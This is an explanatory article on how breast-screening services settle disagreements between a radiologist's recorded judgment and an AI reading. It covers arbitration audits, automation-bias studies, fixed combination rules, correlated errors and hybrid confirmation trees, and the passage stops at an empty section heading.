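# Resolving disagreement between a committed human judgment and an AI output

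## What counts as a disagreement and how it can be settled

In some fields, a person and an AI system judge the same case separately, and someone has to decide what to do when they disagree. Most of the research on how to decide comes from breast screening. European screening services had two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) long before AI arrived, so they already had ways of settling disagreements and years of records of the outcomes.

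A radiologist looks at a mammogram, sees nothing suspicious and records it as normal. Software analyses the same images and marks a small area in the left breast as suspicious. If the radiologist is right, calling the woman back means unnecessary imaging and perhaps a needle biopsy, but if the software is right, sending her home gives a cancer two or three years to grow before her next screening visit, unless she notices it first. The screening service has to decide whether to call her back before anyone knows which is right.

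### Why the human answer comes first

The radiologist in this example committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The order matters because people who see another opinion first tend to drift towards it, which makes their own opinion less useful as a check on it.

English breast screening shows this happening between two humans. The reading software there can show the first reader's opinion to the second reader or hide it, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements across 1,119,191 women. At a woman's first screen, if the first reader had recalled her for further tests, the second reader did too 74.7% of the time when the first opinion was visible and 69.8% of the time when it was hidden. If the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. So second readers who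 could see the first opinion were copying recalls rather than recalling more women in general, and a copied recall looks like agreement and skips arbitration. Hiding the opinion also went with a slightly better yield (22.1% of recalled women had cancer, against 20.6%), but that comparison is less reliable because first readers, who had no opinion to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind.

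A wrong answer from an AI can sway people much more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the "AI" suggestions, and a 30% error rate straight after a perfect run is a harsh test, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a clinic. Still, the drop in accuracy is reason enough to record the human answer first, so that the file keeps the radiologist's judgment of the images alone, whatever they do after seeing the AI's rating.

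### Four outcomes, and the words for counting them

Two yes/no readings have four possible outcomes: both clear the case, both flag it, only the human flags it, or only the AI does. The disagreement rate is the share of all cases that only one of them flags. Since the woman either has cancer or does not, exactly one party is wrong in every disagreement, and a perfect referee would correct all of those errors. A mistake that both make would go uncorrected, because nothing triggers a review.

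Records from pairs of human readers give an idea of how many errors produce no disagreement. In Norway, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women and counted 911 interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between two screening visits. In 735 of these cases, both readers had cleared the earlier mammogram. Many of those cancers probably could not have been detected then, because reviewers who re-examine the earlier mammogram knowing the diagnosis see signs of cancer in only 20 to 25% of interval cancers.

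Treating each judgment as a yes or no is a simplification. Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and a 2, "probably benign", already counts as a flag. An AI system also produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A reader and an AI can also flag the same mammogram for different reasons. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) shows an invasive cancer that the radiologists recalled and the software missed. The software marked some harmless calcifications instead and gave the whole examination 9 out of 10 for suspicion, so the case would count as an agreement if results were compared woman by woman.

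Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reading flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reading clears. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened whom the service calls back, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those called back who turn out to have cancer. Where English second readers could see the first opinion, the service recalled about 42 women in every 1,000 and found cancer in eight or nine of them, a PPV of 20.6%. A service can calculate its recall rate and PPV fairly soon, but measuring sensitivity takes years because it depends on cancers among women whom every reader cleared.

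### Five ways to settle it

The obvious thing is to ask somebody else. In third-reader arbitration a further reader looks at the case and decides, and that decision is final. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) asked for an experienced film reader with more than two years in breast screening, and stressed good specificity as the skill that sets arbitration apart from ordinary reading. (GOV.UK's *Breast screening* page now lists the document as withdrawn.)

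A consensus meeting settles the case by discussion, and local rules determine who makes the final decision. Hackney (2016), in *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, describes meetings of the two original readers, alone or with colleagues, meetings that exclude the original readers, and processes that combine a meeting with a third reader. In Norway, two radiologists discuss the case and consult a third if they cannot agree. In Germany, both readers meet with a third physician, who carries out the follow-up tests. Under the rule in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a case was referred if even one radiologist still wanted a referral after the meeting. Meetings also create group pressure. Hackney cites work on dominant members whose opinion outweighs the rest, and on people shifting towards what they believe others want to hear.

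In a compulsory second look, the same person sees the AI's answer, examines the images again and keeps or changes the first judgment, so no extra reader is needed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists did this and gave a reason each time they changed a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast finding looks. Sometimes the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they just trusted it more than themselves. The person still makes the final decision, but that decision is no longer independent of the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved, on average, about halfway from their own first estimate towards the AI's.

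With an override, the person may go against the AI's output but has to write down why. Nobody else needs to look at the case. The service can later compare the log of overrides with outcomes.

Under an automatic rule, no person makes the final decision. The service decides in advance to recall if either party flags a case (believe-the-positive), or only if both do (believe-the-negative). Hackney calls the either-flag rule "unilateral recall" when both readers are human. Unilateral recall is associated with high recall rates, which is why most services that use two readers add arbitration or a meeting.

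### What happens when two people disagree

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that the European standard is two readers, with an arbiter if they disagree, while in the United States one radiologist normally reads alone. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and estimated sensitivity at 83% for double reading with consensus or arbitration, against 75% for single reading, and specificity at 96% against 95%. The gain in sensitivity looks real, but the gain in specificity may not be, partly because the studies used film rather than digital images. Also, in a separate pool of four cohorts in the guidelines, double reading recalled slightly more women (6,512 per 100,000 against 6,030), though the margin of error includes no difference.

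A second reader adds women to the recall list, and an arbitrator removes some. Across the 99,013 screens in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second radiologist added 612 recalls to the first one's 2,928, and 82 of the extra women had cancer. Public Health England concluded that an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading", only its specificity. That is true compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flags. But a second reader and an arbitrator together can raise both sensitivity and specificity compared with a single reader.

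Services also differ in which cases they send on. Some arbitrate only disagreements, while others, including the Norwegian and German programmes, discuss every case that either reader flags, even when both flagged it. All 46 English centres in the trial behind Cooper and colleagues' data arbitrated disagreements, 13 of them with a third reader and 33 with a group, and some also arbitrated agreed recalls to lower the recall rate. The workload depends heavily on which cases a service sends on and on how readily individual readers flag. A Dublin centre that discussed only disagreements sent 1.3% of its 187,333 screens to a panel of three to five radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*. German consensus conferences discuss up to 25% of examinations, according to Kerschke and colleagues.

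Readers' experience may also affect how often they disagree. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) reports on a Scottish clinic for women with symptoms. There were 36 disagreements in 4,654 mammograms when the team was experienced, and 92 in 3,738 some years later, when more of the readers were new.

Several services have published the outcomes of their arbitrated cases. Garnett (2011) audited two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, where a third reader decides, in *Arbitration cancers*. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* gives the Dublin counts. *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* (Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2023) reports on a clinic in Bath for women with symptoms, where a weekly meeting reviews every proposed recall.

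| Service | Cases sent for a further decision | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 cases sent | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coventry area | 5,635 disagreements | 27% | 128 | 2.3 | Garnett |
| Dublin | 2,565 disagreements | 40% | 108 | 4.2 | Radiology Business |
| Norway | 35,818 disagreements | 25% | 697 | 1.9 | Martiniussen and colleagues |
| Norway | 14,204 agreed flags | 77% | 2,327 | 16.4 | Martiniussen and colleagues |
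| Bath (symptomatic) | 395 proposed recalls, agreed or not | 54% | 51 | 12.9 | Frost and colleagues |

Garnett's headline cancer rate of 8.4% is easy to misread because it covers only the women whom the third reader sent for tests (128 of 1,519). As a share of all 5,635 arbitrations, the figure is 2.3%. Both are fair descriptions of arbitration, but anyone comparing services has to check which one is reported.

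The Norwegian meetings dismissed 3,234 cases that both readers had flagged, so arbitrating such cases may be worth the time even though many of them are cancer. Subtracting one set of Martiniussen and colleagues' counts from another shows that 54 of the women dismissed had a cancer diagnosis before or at the next screening visit, or about 1 in 60. Among the 27,008 disagreements that the meetings dismissed, the figure was 340, or about 1 in 80. Overruling two readers who agreed was therefore only a little riskier per woman than overruling one. These rates are rough because some women did not come back, and some of the cancers will have been new or in a different place. In Dublin, where the count covers only cancers at the original site of concern, there were 12 among 1,285 women who returned.

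The share of cancers whose detection depends on settling a disagreement varies widely. In the Coventry audit, 3.6% of all cancers had gone through arbitration. Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found 8.5% at King's College Hospital in London, and the Dublin figure was 9.4%. In Norway, 23% of screen-detected cancers had a flag from only one of the two readers. Differences in what counts as a flag and in how independent the second reading is could both contribute to this variation. The disputed cancers also tend to be smaller. In Norway the invasive ones had a median diameter of 11 mm, against 14 mm where both readers had flagged, and more of the disputed cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Finding disputed cancers may save lives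 or may lead to treatment of disease that would never have caused harm, and the audits cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

Hackney's 2016 review of 26 papers did not determine whether a third reader or a meeting works better.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

All of those figures come from pairs of humans. As of July 2026, the European Commission favoured using AI to support two readers and advised against a single reader with AI support. It rated the certainty of the evidence on both points as very low. Part of the problem is that different kinds of studies of human–AI disagreement measure different things.

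Researchers can calculate what a rule for settling disagreements must do to sensitivity and specificity from the error rates of the human and the AI, given an assumption about how often both err on the same cases. Tests on recorded judgments replace that assumption with real answers and can show which rule would have scored best on those cases. Simulations on past mammograms do this at the scale of a screening programme, but no arbitrator saw the AI's flags, so the researchers have to assume what one would have decided. Nobody biopsied the women whom both readers cleared, so an AI flag on one of them can count as correct only if a cancer was found later.

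Reader studies record how real arbitrators rule on AI flags. Usually, the test set contains far more cancers than a clinic would see, and no patient is waiting for the result. Experiments in which people revise their own answers measure how often they correct a wrong answer and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one.

Prospective trials and live use show recall, cancer detection and workload together, along with behaviour that nobody planned. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German rollout in which the worklist showed the AI's "normal" tag before anyone had read the images. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. Override logs, which also come from live use, show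 how often people go against an AI and what reasons they give, but they cannot show who was right unless someone links them to outcomes.

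## Automatic rules for combining a human and an AI reading

An automatic rule is the way to settle a disagreement that takes the least work, because nobody has to look at the case again. It is also the easiest to analyse, because its accuracy can be calculated from the human's and the AI's error rates and how much their errors overlap.

### Believe-the-positive and believe-the-negative

Statisticians worked out the two basic rules for combining pairs of medical tests long before radiologists worked with AI. R. J. Marshall's *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989) already used the names believe-the-positive and believe-the-negative. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) surveys the literature on these rules, where they are also called the OR rule and the AND rule.

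Seₕ and Spₕ are the human's sensitivity and specificity, and Seₐ and Spₐ are the AI's. We assume for now that their errors are independent given the truth, so the AI is equally likely to miss a sick person whether the human missed or caught that person. The same holds for false alarms among healthy people.

Under believe-the-positive, a sick person is missed only if both the human and the AI miss them, which happens with probability (1 − Seₕ)(1 − Seₐ). A healthy person is cleared only if both clear them. Under believe-the-negative, a sick person is detected only if both flag them, and a healthy person is falsely flagged only if both make that error.

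| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believe-the-positive | 1 − (1 − Seₕ)(1 − Seₐ) | Spₕ × Spₐ |
| Believe-the-negative | Seₕ × Seₐ | 1 − (1 − Spₕ)(1 − Spₐ) |

Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have the disease. The human has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the AI has 85% and 93%.

| Who decides | Cases found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 healthy) | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
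| Human alone | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| AI alone | 85 | 693 | 11% |
| Believe-the-positive | 97 | 1,153 | 8% |
| Believe-the-negative | 68 | 35 | 66% |

Neither rule improves on the human in both cases found and false alarms. Believe-the-positive finds 17 more cases but produces 658 more false alarms, while believe-the-negative removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 12 more cases. Fanshawe and colleagues, drawing on Marshall, write that believe-the-positive lowers the PPV in most realistic situations and believe-the-negative raises it, as happened here.

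### What a lone flag is worth

The two rules treat agreed cases identically, so the choice between them depends entirely on the cases that only one party flags.

| Outcome | Sick | Healthy | Chance of disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 68 | 35 | 66% |
| Only the human flags | 12 | 460 | 2.5% |
| Only the AI flags | 17 | 658 | 2.5% |
| Neither flags | 3 | 8,747 | 0.03% |

The two readings disagree on 1,148 people, of whom 29 (about 2.5%) are sick. This is well within the range that the Norwegian, Coventry and Dublin services found when two radiologists disagreed (1.9 to 4.2 cancers per 100 disputed cases). Recalling everyone flagged by only one reading raises about 39 false alarms for each extra case found, so it is worthwhile only if missing a case is worse than raising that many false alarms.

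A flag from a fairly good reader is worth little when the AI clears the same case. Likelihood ratios, which measure how far a result shifts the odds of disease, help explain why. The human flags 80% of sick people and 5% of healthy ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 16. The AI clears 15% of sick people and 93% of healthy ones, so a clearance multiplies them by 0.16. The two nearly cancel, and the odds rise only from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 38. In *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002) recommend using likelihood ratios to compare a combined test with its components, because sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions when two yes/no tests are combined.

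If answers on which the human and the AI agree are left unchanged, only four fixed rules are possible: recall on any lone flag, recall on no lone flag, always follow the human, or always follow the AI. In this example, lone human flags and lone AI flags produce almost the same number of false alarms per case found, so a service should treat them alike. This result depends on the accuracy figures used. If the human's specificity were 99% instead of 95%, lone human flags would produce about 8 false alarms per case found, compared with about 40 for lone AI flags. A service that considered a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should then always follow the human, and the AI would not affect its decisions.

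Fanshawe and colleagues also mention recalling a random share of the disputed cases, which lets a service set its error rates anywhere between those of the two simple rules. However, two people with identical results can then get different decisions. A second human deciding the 1,148 disputes could at least look at the images, which none of these rules uses.

### When both make the same mistakes

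Independent errors are a strong assumption when a human and an AI read the same image. A small tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for either to see, and both may mistake a harmless lump for cancer.

Fanshawe and colleagues give the formulas with the assumption removed. Let ρ₊ be the correlation between the two answers among sick people, and ρ₋ the correlation among healthy people. Then define

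c₊ = ρ₊ √(Seₕ(1 − Seₕ)Seₐ(1 − Seₐ)) and c₋ = ρ₋ √(Spₕ(1 − Spₕ)Spₐ(1 − Spₐ)).

Believe-the-positive loses c₊ of its sensitivity and gains c₋ in specificity. Believe-the-negative gains c₊ in sensitivity and loses c₋ in specificity. Here is the same example with equal correlation in both groups, and with the largest overlap that the error rates allow:

| Correlation | Believe-the-positive: cases / false alarms | Believe-the-negative: cases / false alarms | Disagreements | Chance of disease if both flag |
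| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97 / 1,153 | 68 / 35 | 1,148 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 93 / 1,016 | 72 / 172 | 865 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 90 / 878 | 75 / 310 | 583 | 20% |
| Full overlap | 85 / 693 | 80 / 495 | 203 | 14% |

At full overlap, the AI flags everyone the human flags and some others, so believe-the-positive gives the same results as the AI alone and believe-the-negative gives the same results as the human alone. Agreement loses most of its value as evidence well before that point. When both flag someone, the chance of disease is 66% if their errors are independent but 20% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

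Correlation can also be negative, when each party tends to catch what the other misses. Even then, according to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the false-positive rate of believe-the-positive can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates (12% here, or 1,188 people), and the sensitivity of believe-the-negative can't fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one (65%).

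Assuming that two readings err independently can overstate how much combining them improves sensitivity, as a stool test for bowel cancer shows. Fanshawe and colleagues studied 1,309 patients who had the test twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers and had a specificity of 90.1%. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors independent, recalling patients when either result was positive would give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 81%. In fact the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, and specificity was 86%. Ten cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and a test repeated on the same person is probably an extreme case of shared error.

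The effect of correlation also depends on whether the human and the AI share misses, false alarms or both. With a correlation of 0.5 among both sick and healthy people, a lone flag in the 10,000-person example still means about a 2.5% chance of disease, because disagreements about the two groups fall by about the same proportion. If only the misses are correlated, the chance falls to 1.3%, and acting on lone flags produces 76 false alarms per case found. If only the false alarms are correlated, the chance rises to 4.9%, with about 20 false alarms per case found. Unequal correlation can even reverse the usual effect of believe-the-positive on PPV. If the AI also flags everyone the human falsely flags, while the misses stay independent, believe-the-positive finds 97 cases with 693 false alarms, and its PPV is slightly higher than the AI's own.

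So to choose between the two rules, a service needs its radiologists' and its software's readings of the same cases, along with the correct diagnoses. Separate papers on the radiologists and the software aren't enough. Fanshawe and colleagues ask researchers to publish a table of every combination of results against the final diagnosis, and to test a range of correlations where no such table exists.

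### Combining scores

A yes-or-no answer discards most of what a reader knows about a case. If the human and the AI each give a probability of disease instead, a rule can average the two and recall every patient whose average is above a cutoff. A plain average requires no records of how the pair performed together, but both probabilities must be on the same scale. In practice, this means that both readers should be calibrated, so that about 20% of the cases each one rates at 20% turn out to have the disease.

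A weighted average gives more influence to one party. Choosing the weights requires data on how accurate each party is. The weights can also vary from case to case according to each party's confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) applies this idea to recognising objects in pictures and to predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task at which language models do better than people. Calibration is one of its key conditions for a team to outperform both members, because confidence is a poor weight if it doesn't track accuracy.

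People and algorithms also express confidence in different ways. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, build those differences into a statistical model of both parties and use it to study what makes a combination work. This requires more assumptions. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, object that Bayesian models of this type often rely on strong assumptions, such as normally distributed quantities, and that it is hard to draw practical lessons from the models when those assumptions fail.

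In most of the services that this literature might help, the radiologist records "recall" or "normal" without a probability. If that answer is coded as 1 or 0 and averaged with the AI's score, equal weights and a cutoff of one half reproduce the radiologist's decision. Other weights and cutoffs are more useful, but they all amount to applying a low threshold to the AI's score if the radiologist flagged the case and a high one if the radiologist cleared it. No weighting can separate a case that the radiologist nearly recalled from one that looked completely normal, because both are coded as 0.

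Bayes' rule gives a principled way to set those two thresholds. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed the method in 2021, and *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses it. The AI supplies a probability for each possible diagnosis. The human's past record supplies a confusion matrix, a table of how often the human gives each answer for each true diagnosis. The method multiplies the AI's probability for each diagnosis by the rate at which the human gives the observed answer when that diagnosis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. With two diagnoses, this amounts to multiplying the AI's odds by the human's likelihood ratio.

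For the human in the example, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 16 and a clearance multiplies them by about 0.21. If the AI gives a case a 3% chance of disease, a human flag raises that to 33%, and a clearance lowers it to 0.65%. Suppose the service recalls anyone whose chance of disease is above 2.5%, which is the right threshold if a miss is as bad as 39 false alarms. It should then recall flagged cases when the AI's figure is above about 0.16%, and cleared cases only when it is above about 11%.

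One set of cases with known outcomes is enough to train the AI and calibrate its scores, and a different set with human answers and known outcomes is enough to estimate the confusion matrix. The method doesn't need human and AI answers on the same case because it again assumes that the two are independent given the truth.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined prediction can inherit the AI's calibration but, under fairly mild conditions, not the human's. A single answer doesn't show how sure the person was, and a confusion matrix averages over all the easy and hard cases on which the person might have given that answer. Collecting several human readings of the same case, or calibrating the AI separately within the groups of cases that the human can tell apart, would recover some of the lost information.

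The other problem is double-counting. If an AI already extracts all the information in an image, a human reading of the same image adds nothing, but the formula still multiplies it in as new evidence, so the result is too confident. In the 10,000-person example, the formula puts the chance of disease at 66% when both the human and the AI flag it, but the true figure is 20% if the correlation is 0.5.

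Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, a set of everyday pictures with 28,997 classifications by 145 people. They varied how well calibrated an image classifier was and combined each version with a human answer. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictor. They then used photographs of skin lesions and replaced the humans with other models. When the simulated human was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body, the best-calibrated image classifier did give the best combination. When the simulated human was given only the image, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier. This pattern fits the theory, although the doctors were simulated. For screening, it suggests that Bayesian combination should work better where the radiologist has information that the software lacks, such as from earlier films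 or a conversation with the woman.

A service can also train another model to combine the two readings. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a supernova search by Wright and colleagues that merged volunteers' classifications with a neural network's in this way. A trained combiner can learn how the human's and the AI's errors overlap, so it can avoid counting the same evidence twice. But training it requires the AI's output, the human's answer and the correct answer for every case.

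### Why no rule is safe everywhere

All of these methods can help in the right conditions. Several theorems describe how far the conditions matter.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types. On each type, the human and the algorithm each have an average loss (a measure of error), and the pair's loss lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much weight the human gets. They ask when the pair's overall loss can be lower than both the human's and the algorithm's, a property known as complementarity.

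If the weight is the same for every type of case, the pair can't achieve complementarity. The pair's overall loss is then a weighted average of the human's and the algorithm's overall losses, so it can't be lower than both. A rule that settles every dispute by tossing the same weighted coin has this limitation. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

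To be more accurate than both the human and the AI, a combining rule has to give more weight to whichever is better for the case at hand. Donahue and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of patient. On average, the doctor's estimate of disease severity is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm's by 0.5.

| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Pair's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
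| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair does better than either party alone because the doctor and the algorithm do badly on different types of case, and the weights favour whichever is better on each type. In another example, with less extreme differences, weights that favour the wrong party raise the pair's loss to 0.79, which is worse than either alone. The pair can still outperform both parties when they do worse on the same type of case, as long as the gap between their performance varies enough from type to type.

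Combining the two readings can be unfair to some patients. In the table, type 2 patients were better off with the doctor alone (0.35 against 0.46). Donahue and colleagues prove that some group always loses out in this way when the pair beats the algorithm. If the pair improved on the doctor for every type, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the pair couldn't beat the algorithm.

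These results are about averaging losses, not answers. If a doctor rates a patient one grade too high and the algorithm one grade too low, the average of their answers is correct. The model of Donahue and colleagues excludes this kind of cancellation by assumption, so it isn't a reason to avoid averaging scores.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) covers every fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, including rules that average them. It requires only that the rule never be less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the cases look like. The only rules that meet this low standard always follow the same party, with an exception when the other party is completely certain.

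A small example (built with the method of their proof) shows how averaging fails. Take 41 patients, 37 of them sick.

- The human is certain that 36 of the sick patients are sick, and gives a 20% chance to the other five, of whom one is sick.
- The AI is certain about that one sick patient, and gives a 90% chance to the other 40, of whom 36 are sick.

The human and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The four healthy patients get 20% from the human and 90% from the AI, so the average is 55% and the averaging rule wrongly flags all four. Going with the more confident party gives the same result. Among these 41 patients, the human makes one error and the AI makes four. If we add 41 more patients with the roles swapped, the human and the AI each make five errors over all 82, and the averaging rule makes eight.

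Calibration describes each party's predictions separately. The AI's 90% is correct across all the patients who get that score, but badly wrong for those to whom the human gives 20%. Anyone with records of both scores and the outcomes would see that every patient with a 20% and a 90% was healthy, and could classify all 82 correctly. Having such records is one of two solutions to this problem that Peng and colleagues identify. The other is independence between the two predictions, which they say nobody can guarantee for a human and an AI.

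Certainty is an exception because no further information can change a calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1. A probability of 95% isn't enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. It is unclear how much this helps in practice, since radiologists and software are rarely entitled to be certain. The theorem also concerns the worst case and depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the pair instead reports a probability and the penalty is the squared error, a plain average of their two probabilities is never worse than the worse party's own.

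### When the pair beats both members

Campagner and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They don't look for a rule that is safe everywhere, and instead ask what must be true of a set of decisions, however someone reached them, for the pair to have been more accurate than both the human and the AI. Each case has one of eight patterns, according to whether the human, the AI and the final decision were right or wrong. If agreed answers always stand, two of the eight can't occur, and the disputes fall into four groups:

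| Dispute settled in favour of | That party was right | That party was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human | a | b |
| The AI | c | d |

If r is the number of cases that both the human and the AI got right from the start, the final decisions are right in r + a + c cases. The AI alone would have been right in r + b + c cases, because it had the correct answer wherever the human won a dispute wrongly. The human alone would have been right in r + a + d cases. The final decisions are therefore right in a − b more cases than the AI alone and c − d more than the human alone.

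So the pair beats the AI exactly when a is greater than b, and beats the human exactly when c is greater than d. That is, the human must be right in most of the disputes decided in the human's favor, and the AI must be right in most of those decided in the AI's favor. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, and the equivalence is their first theorem.

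A rule can settle most disputes correctly and still do worse than always following the AI. Suppose that in 100 disputes, the rule sides with the AI 90 times and is right in 80 of them, and sides with the human 10 times and is right in 4. The rule gets 84 disputes right, but always following the AI would have got 86 right, because the AI was right in 6 of the disputes where the rule sided with the human.

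A service needs to check only one of the conditions, because a pair that beats its more accurate member also beats the other. If the AI is more accurate, whether the pair beats it depends only on the disputes settled in the human's favour. Campagner and colleagues applied the test to seven clinical datasets, and the pair beat both members in three of them.

They also cover decisions that overturn an agreed answer, as a consensus meeting might. Let e be the number of agreed wrong answers that the final decision corrects, and f the number of agreed right answers that it makes wrong. The pair's lead over the AI is then a − b + e − f, and its lead over the human is c − d + e − f. Overturning agreed answers therefore helps if it corrects more of them than it makes wrong.

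The theorem counts every error equally, which is a serious limitation in screening. In the 10,000-person example with independent errors, believe-the-negative makes 67 errors, far fewer than the human's 515 or the AI's 708. But it misses 32 sick people, while the human misses 20 and the AI 15. Declaring everyone healthy would miss all 100 sick people and still make fewer errors than either the human or the AI. Campagner and colleagues note that believe-the-negative may do better when the condition is rare and believe-the-positive when it is common.

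The counting argument still works when a miss and a false alarm are not equally bad. Each healthy person counts once and each sick person counts k times, where k is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Under believe-the-negative, the human's reading stands whenever only the AI flags a person, which is right for 658 healthy people and wrong for 17 sick ones. The pair therefore does better than the AI alone only if 658 is greater than 17k, so k must be less than about 39.

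## A second human as tiebreaker: theory and tests on recorded judgments

As an alternative to fixed rules, *Confirmation trees* (2023) proposed calling in a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues worked out the theory of this procedure and tested it on six sets of recorded judgments.

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working independently, makes the final decision. Every final decision therefore matches the judgment of at least one person.

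### Accuracy and cost

Suppose each human is right in a share h of cases and the AI in a share m, and all errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first human and the AI are both right, with probability hm.
- The first human and the tiebreaker are right and the AI is wrong, with probability h(1 − m)h.
- The AI and the tiebreaker are right and the first human is wrong, with probability (1 − h)mh.

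These add up to h² + 2h(1 − h)m. Whatever the AI's answer is, the tree is right if both humans would be right and wrong if both would be wrong. If the two humans would differ, the final answer is the AI's.

The first human reads every case and the second reads only the disputes, so the expected number of human readings per case is one plus the disagreement rate, or 1 + h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m.

The natural comparison is a majority vote of three humans taken in sequence: two people read every case, and a third reads it if they differ. This is the same tree with a human in the AI's place, so its accuracy is h² + 2h(1 − h)h. It needs 2 + 2h(1 − h) readings. With humans who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the two procedures compare as follows:

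| Who decides | Accuracy | Human readings per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human | 80% | 1 |
| Majority of three humans | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 92.8% | 1.26 |
| AI alone | 90% | 0 |

The tree is more accurate than the human majority exactly when the AI is more accurate than a single human. If the AI is only as good as a human, the two procedures are equally accurate, but the tree saves one reading per case.

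### When human tiebreaking lowers accuracy

The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both humans oppose the AI. This helps if the humans are right, which happens with probability h²(1 − m), and hurts if the AI is right, which happens with probability (1 − h)²m. So the tree beats the AI alone only while

m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

The right-hand side is the chance that two humans who agree are correct.

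| Human accuracy | AI accuracy above which the tree does worse than the AI alone |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

If the humans are right 80% of the time and the AI 97%, the tree is right 95% of the time. The service would then be paying for human judgments and getting less accurate decisions than the AI would make alone.

The same limit follows from an older result about committees. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give each member a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. A majority of three is better than its best member if the other two members' weights add up to more than the best member's. Adding logarithms means multiplying odds, so two humans who are each right 80% of the time (4 to 1) can outweigh an AI with odds below 16 to 1, or 94.1% accuracy. If the tiebreaker is right 90% of the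 time (9 to 1), the limit rises to 36 to 1, or 97.3%.

Past the limit, the most accurate rule is to follow the AI alone. This situation isn't rare in a group of three. *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reports a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush that drew the members' accuracies evenly between 50% and 100%. Following the most accurate member was the best rule in 67.5% of the groups, and a majority vote was best in the other 32.5%.

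### When the errors overlap

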